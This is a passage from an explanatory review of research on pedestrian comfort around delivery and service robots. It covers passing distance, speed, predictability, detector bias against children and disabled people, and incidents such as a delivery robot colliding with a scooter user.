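Here *C* is comfort, *d* is the passing distance, *a* sets how high comfort can rise and *σ* sets how much distance people need. The fitted value of *a* was 5.71, and *σ* was 44 centimetres when the robot came closer with each pass and 34 centimetres when it moved further away. At 80 centimetres, the curve gives a comfort rating of 5.6 in the first case and 6.4 in the second.

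When the centres of the person and the robot were 80 centimetres apart, the gap between them was about 36 centimetres. Comfort ratings levelled off at 90 centimetres, where the gap was about 46 centimetres, almost exactly the edge of Hall's intimate zone. But comfort rose gradually, without a jump at that boundary, so a designer still has to choose how much discomfort is acceptable.

The zones also don't account for speed or direction. In the second experiment, an industrial vehicle passed people at 0.35 to 1.7 metres per second. Comfort generally fell as speed rose, but at distances of 80 centimetres or more, people were more comfortable at 0.8 metres per second than at 0.35. They often had to wait for the slow robot to finish its run, and they may have wondered why it was moving so slowly when they had seen it go faster.

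People also rated being overtaken by the robot as less comfortable than passing it head-on. A person can see an oncoming robot and judge where it is going, but usually has to track one behind them by sound. The comparison is imperfect, because the lab was short and the robot often failed to get past people at 1.25 metres per second. In an earlier experiment by the same group, people standing still were also less comfortable when a robot passed behind them.

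### Speed and time to collision in a hallway

Jafari and colleagues compared distance with other features of the robot's movement. Their 32 volunteers each walked towards the robot five times, and 158 of the 160 trials produced usable data. Half the volunteers met the robot only at 1.4 metres per second, a brisk walking pace, and the other half only at 2.8. Mean comfort was 4.04 out of 5 at the lower speed and 3.56 at the higher one. Jafari and colleagues note that *The Impact of Delivery Robot Speed on Passersby's Perceived Comfort and Safety* (Song, Preuschoff and colleagues, 2025) also found less comfort at higher speeds, among people who watched videos of a robot.

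The effect of speed is less certain than the number of trials suggests. The statistical test treated all 158 trials as separate evidence, but each person met the robot at only one speed. The comparison is therefore between two groups of 16 people, who may have used the rating scale differently. The gap also closed during the experiment, from average ratings of 4.25 for the slower robot and 3.44 for the faster one on the first trial to 3.81 for both by the fifth. Neither group's trend was statistically significant. Jafari and colleagues found no sign that people were getting used to the robot, but they averaged the two groups together, which would hide opposite trends.

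Comfort rose sharply at a minimum distance of around 0.5 metres and then levelled off. The researchers suggest that robots should stay at least that far away from people. But they tested only fast robots, so the result doesn't show how much room people want from one that drives at 0.3 metres per second.

Comfort was most closely related to projected time to collision, which is the distance between the person and the robot divided by the rate at which that distance is shrinking. If ***d*** is the robot's position relative to the person and ***v*** the velocity at which the two are approaching each other, then

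projected time to collision = |***d***|² / (***d*** · ***v***)

Unlike ordinary time to collision, the projected time has a value even when the person and the robot are going to miss each other. Suppose they move in opposite directions along parallel lines a distance *L* apart, with a combined speed *V*. When the robot is a distance *x* ahead, the projected time is (*x*² + *L*²)/(*xV*). It reaches its minimum, 2*L*/*V*, when *x* equals *L*. For a gap of 1 metre and a person walking at 1.2 metres per second, the minimum is 0.77 seconds with the slower robot and 0.50 seconds with the faster one.

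The measure therefore combines distance and speed, which may be why it correlated most strongly with comfort. Its correlation was 0.27, where 0 means no relation and 1 is the maximum, compared with 0.22 for minimum distance and 0.21 for speed. These correlations are modest, and the paper reports no test of whether the difference between 0.27 and 0.22 is more than chance. Two other features, the sideways distance at the moment of passing and the sharpness of the robot's tightest turn, had no statistically significant relation to comfort.

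### What the odds ratio of 3.67 means

Jafari and colleagues also combined six features of the robot's movement into a predictor of whether someone would give a rating of 4 or 5, which they counted as comfortable. These are the results for the 145 trials with complete data:

| Prediction | Rated 4 or 5 | Rated 1 to 3 | Odds of being comfortable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable | 64 | 18 | 3.56 |
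| Not comfortable | 31 | 32 | 0.97 |

The odds of a person being comfortable were 3.67 times as high when the predictor labelled them comfortable as when it didn't (an odds ratio of 3.56 / 0.97). The probability of being comfortable rose much less, from 49% to 78%.

The paper's abstract instead describes the figure as how many times more likely a person labelled comfortable is to be comfortable than uncomfortable. That number is 3.56, the odds in the first row. The two figures are similar only because the odds in the second row are close to even.

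Despite its high odds ratio, the predictor was barely more accurate than a rule that called everyone comfortable. It was right in 96 of the 145 trials, and the rule would have been right in 95. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the predictor's thresholds by looking at the same trials they tested it on, so it would probably do worse with new people.

The volunteers thought the robot was driving itself, but an operator was steering it by remote control. They were therefore rating human steering at a fixed speed, and an autonomous robot may move differently. The volunteers were also young, with an average age of 26, and 20 of the 32 were already familiar with mobile robots. Before the trials, they rated their trust in the safety of such robots at an average of 3.84 out of 5. Older or warier people might have been less comfortable.

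### Two algorithms and a hidden driver

The same researchers compared the operator with two navigation algorithms in *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (Jafari, Nguyen and Liu, 2026). Both algorithms use the social force model, in which a simulated force pushes the robot away from people. The force depends on distance in one algorithm and on projected time to collision in the other. All 32 volunteers encountered both algorithms. Their ages and trust ratings match those in the other paper exactly, and the operator's trials appear to be the same, so the two papers don't provide independent evidence about speed.

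| What controlled the robot | Mean closest distance (m) | Mean shortest projected time (s) | Median comfort | Middle half of comfort ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance-based algorithm | 0.73 | 0.58 | 3 | 2 to 4 |
| Time-based algorithm | 0.99 | 1.01 | 4 | 3 to 4 |
| Operator, 1.4 m/s | 0.95 | 0.71 | 4 | 4 to 5 |
| Operator, 2.8 m/s | 1.02 | 0.53 | 4 | 3 to 4 |

People were more comfortable with the time-based algorithm than with the distance-based one. But the time-based robot was also slower and kept 26 centimetres further away, so this doesn't show that time to collision is what people care about.

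More surprisingly, people preferred the operator's robot to the time-based one, though the difference was only just statistically significant. The time-based robot kept about the same distance as the operator's slower robot, allowed people more time and drove more slowly near them. Jafari and colleagues think people preferred the operator's robot because it seemed smoother. People gave it a median of 5 for smoothness and the algorithms 4. The researchers don't yet know which features of a movement make it seem smooth. The fixed speed also kept the operator from driving as well as possible. In pilot tests without a fixed speed, operators frequently slowed down.

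The stability in the paper's title is a mathematical property. The researchers prove that the robot's speed and other quantities stay within limits while the robot and a person react to each other, provided that the person's reactions are also limited. A robot that is stable in this sense can still make people uncomfortable when they meet it.

### A robot whose movements people can predict

People also predict what the robot will do, and they seem more comfortable when this is easy. In *Comfortable Crossing Strategies for Robots* (2024), the group behind the passing-distance experiments had robots cross people's paths. People were most comfortable when the robot kept going straight or stopped, and less comfortable when it changed direction. The researchers concluded that a robot's predictability affects comfort more than distance does. Effort is another possible explanation, since people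 were also less comfortable when they had to change their own path.

Shiba and colleagues, at the Toyota subsidiary Woven by Toyota, ran a pilot study with ten people to find out what a delivery robot should do when it meets someone head-on in a narrow corridor and can't keep going straight. Operators controlled the robot by hand. When it moved aside only 2 or 4 metres from a person, the abrupt movement made people feel less safe. Six metres still felt uncomfortably close, and at 10 metres some people found the movement confusing. The researchers settled on 8 metres, which is well inside Hall's public zone.

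The robot's speeds in the main study help explain why late avoidance is a problem. It could move sideways at no more than 0.2 metres per second, so moving 35 centimetres took at least 1.75 seconds. If the robot drives forward at 0.4 metres per second and a person walks towards it at 1.2 metres per second, they meet in 1.25 seconds when they start 2 metres apart, and in 5 seconds when they start 8 metres apart.

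People in the pilot generally rated stopping lowest, which seems to contradict the crossing experiments. But a robot that stops before crossing someone's path leaves that path clear, while one that stops in the middle of a corridor is still in the way. One participant in the main study said of the robot's stopping, "it also kind of stops me". The pilot also tested a robot that drove along one side from the start. It never changed course, but some people were anxious because they couldn't tell whether it might suddenly do so.

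In the main study, 42 company employees met an autonomous robot in a mock corridor with 1.6 metres of usable width. The robot either changed lanes 8 metres away or used one of three simpler behaviours: keeping a nearly constant speed, slowing down within 1.2 metres of the person, or stopping at that distance. In head-on meetings, people rated the early lane change safest and smoothest, with an average safety score of 5.15 out of 7. They also found it more polite than slowing down or keeping a constant speed, though it didn't get them down the corridor any faster.

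Moving early may not be the only reason the lane change made people more comfortable. After changing lanes, the robot drove 45 centimetres from the wall, compared with 65 centimetres in the other conditions, so people had 20 centimetres more room, which matters at such close range. At blind corners, where the robot couldn't see people early, no behaviour was clearly best. Some participants wanted a visible sign that the robot had noticed them, and others preferred it to carry on as normal.

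Engineers can also build predictability into a robot's planner. Chiva Gil, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability Awareness For Efficient and Robust Multi-Agent Coordination*, had a robot apply its prediction model to itself, to estimate where others would expect it to go. The planner then adds a penalty for departing from that expectation:

total cost = Σ [*J*<sub>k</sub> + *λγ*<sup>k</sup>*D*(*q*<sub>k</sub>, *p*<sub>k</sub>)]

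*J*<sub>k</sub> is the ordinary cost at step *k*, such as distance from the goal. *D* measures how far the planned position *q*<sub>k</sub> departs from the predicted position *p*<sub>k</sub>, using the same formula as Bayesian surprise. The weight *λ* sets how much predictability counts, and *γ*, which is less than 1, makes later steps count less.

In one test, a simulated car drove among recordings of human drivers. Across four traffic scenes, it collided in 27% to 87% of runs without the penalty and in none with a moderate penalty. With a larger penalty, it collided in 23% of runs in one scene. Too large a penalty can also stop a robot from doing its job. In another test, an imaginary observer wrongly expected the robot to head for a different goal. When the penalty was large, the robot did what the observer expected and never reached its own goal.

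These results concern collisions and coordination. Nobody rated the car's behaviour, and the recorded drivers couldn't react to it. "Predictable" here means predictable to the robot's own model, which may not match what a person nearby expects.

### The same path from different viewpoints

Developers often judge a robot's path from above, on a screen. Agrawal and colleagues tested whether this gives the same impression as meeting the robot. Twenty-four people wore virtual-reality headsets and watched a robot drive through two groups of pedestrians. They saw each path from overhead, from the position of the nearest pedestrian, whom the robot passed at 0.95 metres, and from that of another pedestrian, whom it passed at 2.53 metres.

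People found the same paths more disturbing from the nearer position than from overhead. Averaged over the three versions of the robot's behaviour, disturbance was 2.7 out of 7 from nearby, 2.3 from overhead and 2.2 from further away, so even the nearby view was only mildly disturbing. The similar ratings from overhead and further away suggest that closeness mattered more than seeing the robot through a pedestrian's eyes. Sociability ratings were lower from nearby than from further away, but the nearby and overhead ratings did not differ by a statistically significant amount.

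In one version, the robot nodded at the participant as it approached. From the nearer position, this raised average sociability from 3.5 to 4.5 but didn't reduce disturbance. The robot also slowed to 60% of its normal speed while nodding, so the nod may not have been the only cause.

Virtual reality leaves out the robot's noise and any real risk of being hit. Agrawal and colleagues expect a physical robot might provoke stronger reactions. Overhead views and videos are useful for comparing paths, but developers who rely on them may therefore underestimate how strongly the nearest person reacts.

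### Whether adapting to unpredictable people improves comfort

The policies that give unpredictable people more room have improved comfort only in simulations that calculate it from distances. In the hallway trials, a score based only on distance would have ranked the operator's two speeds in the wrong order. The operator's robot came slightly closer to people at 1.4 metres per second than at 2.8, but its average comfort rating was about half a point higher at the slower speed.

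More room probably helps people feel comfortable. Pohland and colleagues used discomfort distances from 20 to 70 centimetres in training. Widening the gap across that range would raise average comfort from about 5.2 to 6.6 out of 7, based on the curve that Neggers and colleagues fitted for the Pepper robot. But predictable people would presumably benefit just as much as unpredictable ones.

*Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot* (Jafari, Tsai and Liu, 2026) reports one of the few tests of whether people feel more comfortable meeting a robot that predicts their movement. Ten male volunteers each walked towards a robot 20 times. The researchers again used the distance-based and time-based algorithms, with and without a two-second forecast that assumed the person would keep moving at constant velocity. Adding the forecast made no significant difference to rated comfort with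 either algorithm.

Ten young men from similar backgrounds are too few to rule out a modest benefit, and the researchers hadn't tuned the algorithms for use with the forecast. The volunteers were also walking normally, so the experiment doesn't show how an unpredictable person would feel. The time-based robot almost stopped just before it reached people, and some of them took this as hesitation and felt less comfortable. A robot that brakes whenever its model confidence falls could have the same effect.

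Researchers can also easily end up excluding people who behave unusually. Shiba and colleagues left one participant out of their analysis for deliberately provoking the robot, which is reasonable in a study of ordinary residents but removes the kind of encounter that matters here. For a direct test, researchers could ask some participants to stop, turn back or zigzag, and compare an adaptive robot with one that keeps the same average distance from everyone. They would also need to ask the other people in the corridor how comfortable and safe they felt, because a robot that swerves away from one person may become harder for everyone else to predict.

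## People whom robots misread

Recordings of pedestrians contain few children, wheelchair users, blind people or people with an unusual gait, so software built from those recordings is more likely to mispredict how these people move. A robot can also mispredict people who are well represented in the recordings, because some of them walk differently when a robot is there.

### Failing to detect and failing to predict

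A robot's software may fail to detect a child or a wheelchair user in the camera image, or it may detect them but predict the wrong path. If the software misses someone, it predicts no path for them. If a laser scanner still registers something there, the robot may treat the person as a fixed obstacle, in effect predicting that they will stay still. Recordings that show what people look like help with detection, but the software needs recordings of how they move to predict their paths.

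Most of the evidence concerns detection, and much of it comes from research on cars. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images taken from vehicles. Two annotators had labelled the people in the images as children or adults by their appearance. On average, the detectors' miss rate was 20.14 percentage points higher for children than for adults. The gaps between men and women (1.19 points) and between people with dark and light skin (0.44 points) were much smaller, although at night the detectors missed more women than men.

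The annotators labelled only people who were at least 50 pixels tall in the image and almost fully visible, so the gap between children and adults isn't due to people too far away to make out. Children still appear smaller than adults at the same distance, which probably explains part of the gap.

Older detectors had the same weakness. In *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, Brandão (2019) found that the 24 best detectors on a standard test all missed children more often than adults, on average 1.4 times as often. Only about 41 of the 589 people in the images were children, so the ratio is rough. Brandão suggests that the detectors had mainly learned what adults look like, and that children are also harder to detect because they are small and often run, play or bend down. The most accurate detector missed children nearly twice as often as adults, but it missed fewer children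 than the next-best one. A designer who chose the detector with the smallest gap between children and adults could therefore get one that misses more children.

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) also found that detectors were more likely to miss people standing with their legs together, people seen from the side and people whose lower body was hidden. Someone with their legs together is often standing still, and many navigation policies are trained without examples of people standing still. The study tested some of the same detectors as Li and colleagues, so it doesn't show whether newer software has narrowed the gap for children.

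These figures may not carry over to robots on pavements. They count misses in single images, whereas a robot gets many images of a person as it approaches, and often has a laser scanner too. Still, Fortune (2016) reported that a slow-moving security robot ran over a young boy at a shopping centre in California that year, without seriously injuring him.

### Wheelchairs, canes and guide dogs

Detectors can learn to recognise wheelchairs more reliably than canes. For *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) filmed volunteers with wheelchairs, walking frames and canes in a car park in Montréal, then trained seven detectors to distinguish nine kinds of pedestrian. They scored the detectors out of 100, counting both missed people and wrong labels. The best scores were 72 for people propelling their own wheelchairs, 44 for pedestrians without a mobility aid and 14 for cane users. Canes are thin,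 and the detectors often confused cane users with other pedestrians. A robot that made this mistake would still detect the person, but it would predict their path as if they had no cane.

Tracking was also unreliable. In one test video with 35 tracks, the best combination of detector and tracker produced 451. In another, with 17 tracks, it produced 34. A robot that needs several seconds of a person's movement to judge how well its model fits them has to begin again if the software loses that person and starts a new track.

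The volunteers were graduate students who did not need the wheelchairs and canes they used. The recordings therefore show what this equipment looks like, but are a poor guide to how people who depend on it move.

*Text to Blind Motion* (Kim, Sengupta and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a study of real users' movements. Ten blind people and one with low vision walked eight routes through city streets with their own canes or guide dogs. They wore motion sensors, and another sensor tracked the cane or dog. The paper points out that blind pedestrians may veer in open spaces, stop to explore a kerb by touch, or step into the road without first turning to face it. A robot that relies on the direction someone is facing to predict where they will go could get all of these wrong.

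Kim and colleagues tested software that generates human movement from a written description, such as one of a blind man searching for the post with the button at a crossing. They measured how far the generated movements were from real ones.

| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| 144 hours of other people's movement | 11.2 |
| 2.8 hours of the blind participants' movement | 3.3 |
| Both, in that order | 8.6 |

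The much larger collection made the result worse, even when the software later learned from the blind participants. This suggests that adding a few disabled people to a huge dataset may not be enough.

The evidence on prediction is weaker than these scores suggest. When the researchers instead measured the average error in the position of the whole body, the version trained only on other people did slightly better (3.23 against 3.36). Training on the blind participants improved predictions for the arms and the mobility aid, but a robot mainly needs to know where a person will be. The study also did not include sighted people on the same routes, so it doesn't show that blind people's paths are harder to predict.

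No study seems yet to have measured how well standard predictors work for people in wheelchairs or on mobility scooters, but there are good reasons to expect errors. Someone on foot can step sideways, while a wheelchair or scooter has to turn first. Suppose a robot's planner relies on an approaching scooter user to move 45 centimetres aside. A scooter travelling at 1.5 metres per second and 20 degrees off course needs 0.9 seconds and about 1.2 metres of pavement to do this, not counting the time it takes to turn. A wheelchair user may also leave the direct route to reach a dropped kerb. To a robot with no data on kerbs, this would look much like the detour round the coffee spill in the experiment by Fisac and colleagues.

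Both kinds of failure can affect the same person. *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles* (Moura, 2022), a policy brief for an American disability rights organisation, describes a test in which a system was given images of a woman who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet. The system did not recognise her as a person, and its output was to drive on through the junction. This is a second-hand account of a single test, so it can't show how common such failures are.

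### The collision in West Hollywood

On 12 September 2025, Mark Chaney, a therapist with cerebral palsy, was riding home on his mobility scooter in West Hollywood when he met a Serve Robotics delivery robot. In Fox Business' *Man with cerebral palsy films delivery robot colliding with mobility scooter*, he said the robot kept blocking him, and when he finally passed, "it cut me off and then stopped", so his scooter hit the back of it. He also said the robot then backed into him.

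Serve said that its system for predicting pedestrians' intentions and yielding to them "instead caused the robot to impede their way", according to Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times report. Because it had sensed a pedestrian close by, the robot then came to a full stop, which the company calls its fail-safe state. Chaney was accelerating to get round the robot at the time, and he says his scooter has malfunctioned since. Serve denies that the robot reversed, according to the entertainment website Suggest.

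The two accounts agree that the robot got in his way. This may have been a version of the reciprocal dance, in which the robot and the person keep moving to the same side. The case shows that software designed to give way can block somebody, and that an emergency stop can lead to a collision when a person is close behind. A scooter driver may need a second to react, and at 1.5 metres per second the scooter travels 1.5 metres in that time.

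It is much less clear why the robot blocked him. Serve didn't explain in its statement whether the software recognised the scooter, or whether it predicted Chaney's path wrongly or predicted it correctly and then chose a bad movement. Chaney suggested that someone on foot might have had the same trouble. The collision therefore doesn't prove that the robot had too little data on scooters, and one case isn't enough to tell how often such collisions happen.

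Sudden movements by robots have hurt other people too. According to a police report that 404 Media obtained, a delivery robot at Arizona State University knocked over an employee after "abruptly changing direction". It started to drive away, then reversed towards her while she was still on the ground.

### How people behave when a robot is there

Most recordings of pedestrians contain no robot, so models trained on them have no examples of how people react to one. In *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (Cheon and Shin, 2025), two researchers spent a week in each of two Seoul districts walking alongside delivery robots. The robots had been operating there for more than a year, so they were no longer a novelty. People consistently gave way to the robots, which rarely moved aside for them. When somebody was in the way, a robot sounded a car horn or played a recorded request to pass, but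 it did neither for banners, boxes, dogs or other robots.

Reactions varied with the place and the time of day. In the busier district, people walked fast and looked straight ahead, and many noticed the knee-high robot only at the last moment. In the quieter district, some stopped to watch it or touched it, and a few opened its food compartment. Office workers on their way to lunch tended to find the robots a nuisance, while those coming back sometimes patted them. A predictor could therefore predict the same person's behaviour well at noon and badly an hour later. Cheon and Shin describe these findings as partial because their paper is mainly about their method.

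If nearly everyone steps aside for a robot, a model trained on the robot's recordings will learn to predict that the next person will too. A planner that relies on this prediction could drive towards somebody who can't step aside, such as a wheelchair user on a narrow pavement.

People in some places don't make room for robots. In the experiment by Stratton and colleagues, participants in Michigan tended to move further into the robot's way. In *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), Yu, Wang and colleagues placed a robot in public spaces in Sydney and made it look stuck. In the first days, most people walked past without paying it much attention. Adding a waving flag did not significantly increase the number who got involved, so the researchers added a beep. They note that elsewhere passers-by have pushed delivery robots out of the snow and cleared obstacles for them.

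A robot's driving can also make people move erratically. Brown and colleagues describe what they call the halting problem, based on six hours of video of cleaning robots at an airport. A robot stops suddenly, and the people nearby stop too, because they can't tell whether it is waiting for them or about to set off. Everyone may then hesitate for a while. If the robot's software scores people by how well its model fits them, these hesitations could lower its confidence and make the robot stop again.

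Brown and colleagues identify two other gaps in the robots' software, in how it handles groups and places. People generally avoid walking through a group, and can see that a parent and child belong together even when some distance apart. A robot that tracks them separately might treat the space between them as a free path, just as the child runs back to the parent. People's behaviour also depends on where they are. A person standing near an airport gate may be waiting to board and could join a queue at any moment. A model based only on positions and speeds can't predict this.

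### Children who obstruct a robot

Some people get in a robot's way on purpose. Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues (2015), in *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots*, studied a robot in a Japanese shopping centre. Children persistently blocked its path, and some insulted, kicked or punched it. If a robot stops whenever someone is close, children like these can keep it from moving for as long as they like.

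The researchers built a statistical model of when such abuse was likely and combined it with a simulation of how pedestrians move. The robot could then estimate the risk of abuse and leave before it started, heading for adults or places with more people. In tests in the shopping centre, this reduced abuse.

A child's behaviour is quite easy to predict once their aim is known. A child who wants to block the robot will go wherever the robot is heading. A constant-velocity forecast fails here because the child changes direction whenever the robot does. The escape plan classified anyone shorter than 1.4 metres as a child, but many people sitting in wheelchairs are below that height. A robot that applied the same rule on a pavement might avoid wheelchair users as if they were children about to attack it.

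### Six simulated reactions

Developers can practise for some of these encounters in HuNavSim, a free simulator by Pérez-Higueras, Otero and colleagues (2023). Its pedestrians move according to the social force model, but each can have one of six reactions to a robot.

| Reaction | What the simulated person does |
|---|---|
| Regular | Treats the robot as another pedestrian |
| Impassive | Treats the robot as an obstacle |
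| Surprised | Stops walking and turns to look at the robot |
| Curious | Slowly approaches the robot, then returns to the original route after 30 seconds |
| Scared | Keeps away, with an extra push from the robot and a lower top speed |
| Threatening | Keeps walking in front of the robot to block it, then gives up after 40 seconds |

The times are defaults that users can change. The simulator can also report results separately for each reaction, so a robot's good performance among regular pedestrians doesn't hide poor performance among threatening ones.

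The simulator's varied reactions are a clear improvement on crowds in which everyone follows the same rule, but engineers scripted them. Users decide how many people have each reaction, so the simulator can't predict how common each one will be on a real street. Real people also vary in how they react. An office worker might be impassive on the way to lunch and curious on the way back. A robot trained in the simulator could also learn to wait 40 seconds for a threatening person to lose interest, which wouldn't work with a child who stayed interested for longer.

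### Whether "unpredictable" is a fair label

There is a strong case for robots being more careful around people whose movements don't fit the model. A robot that treats a scooter user like any other pedestrian may rely on a sidestep that the user doesn't make. In simulations by Pohland and colleagues, the policy with the fewest collisions included giving people with high scores more room. The label also describes only how well the model fits a person, whatever the reason.

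The objection to calling people "unpredictable" is that the word will be heard as a description of the person. Moura argues that software fails to recognise some people because of decisions its designers made, not because those people are harder to recognise. The brief is especially critical of calling disabled people "edge cases". Disability is not rare. Michele Lee, in *The Americans With Disabilities Act (ADA) Is For Everyone*, an article for Serve, puts the share of Americans with a disability at one in four. Robot companies do also face odd encounters that are rare. According to Fortune (2025), a co-founder of Serve told a conference that one of its robots had frozen in front of a pet baby goat.

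Moura goes a little too far in denying that some people are harder to recognise. Even after training on thousands of images that included cane users, detectors still confused them with other pedestrians. But designers decide how much effort to put into a difficult case, and whether to release a robot before solving it. The worry about blame is also realistic. After Chaney posted his video, some viewers accused him of staging the collision, and he received death threats.

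The label "unpredictable" can also inconvenience the people it is meant to protect. Suppose, using invented rates, that a robot judges 5% of people on foot and 30% of wheelchair users unpredictable, and stops whenever it does so. Someone who meets ten robots a week would face a stopped robot about once a fortnight on foot, but three times a week in a wheelchair, and would find it harder to get round in the wheelchair. No study seems to have measured the real rates, but a model that fits wheelchair users badly would produce a difference of this kind.

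The objection is therefore much stronger against some forms of caution than others. Passing a wheelchair user with an extra half-metre of space doesn't inconvenience them if the pavement is wide. A robot that stops in front of them, or swerves from side to side to give way, can leave them worse off than if it had kept to one side. If the same kinds of people keep getting high scores, engineers should treat that as a fault in the model and fix it.

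### Better data, better tests and caution for everyone

Collecting more street footage alone is an inefficient way to improve the data, because so little of it shows wheelchair users. Researchers can get recordings more quickly by recruiting and paying wheelchair users, as Kim and colleagues did with their blind participants. They need to handle these recordings carefully, because details about someone's disability can expose them to discrimination. Moura calls for strict rules on the use of the data and warns against replacing real people with synthetic data. Brandão notes that some countries may restrict photographing children.

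Some useful data involve no personal details. Moura recommends recording where dropped kerbs are, and Lee writes that Serve uses its robots' data to help map broken or missing ones. With such a map, a predictor could treat a wheelchair user's detour to a dropped kerb as a likely route.

Disabled people also need to take part in the testing. After the collision, Serve said it had designed and tested its robots to drive safely around wheelchairs and similar devices, so a company's assurance that it has done tests is not enough. Lee, who uses a wheelchair and works on accessibility at Serve, helps develop and test features such as extra sounds and lights. These may help people notice a robot, but they don't stop it from blocking the pavement. In useful tests, wheelchair, scooter and cane users would meet the robot head-on, overtake it and try to get past when it stops, and the results would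 be published.

Chaney asked Serve to set up an accessibility council. Such councils can bring problems to a company's attention, but Tyson (2025), in *A wheelchair user crossed the street*, is sceptical of them. Speaking about driverless cars for DREDF, which also published Moura's brief, she said companies had set up disability councils without making wheelchair-accessible vehicles a priority. In a letter for a hearing on driverless cars, DREDF (2026) asked for disabled members on any national advisory council and for safety cases that include disability. A safety case is a company's documented argument that its vehicle is safe enough to use. Requiring safety cases that cover disability would make sense for delivery robots too. Moura also wants outside experts and disabled people to audit the software before it can hurt anyone.

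A robot can drive carefully without guessing anyone's age or whether they are disabled. It can keep enough distance to stop for everybody, and not rely on people to step aside until they have started to. It can also pull over early and stay on one side, leaving a gap wide enough for a wheelchair. These rules would still protect a cane user whom the camera software had labelled an ordinary pedestrian.

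Rules that don't mention groups can still affect them unequally. An unpredictability score based only on movement will tend to be higher for people who were missing from the training data, even if the software has no information about their disability. To detect this, engineers have to compare collisions, delays and blocked paths across groups, so they need to know during testing who uses a wheelchair or a cane, even if the robot never uses that information on the street.
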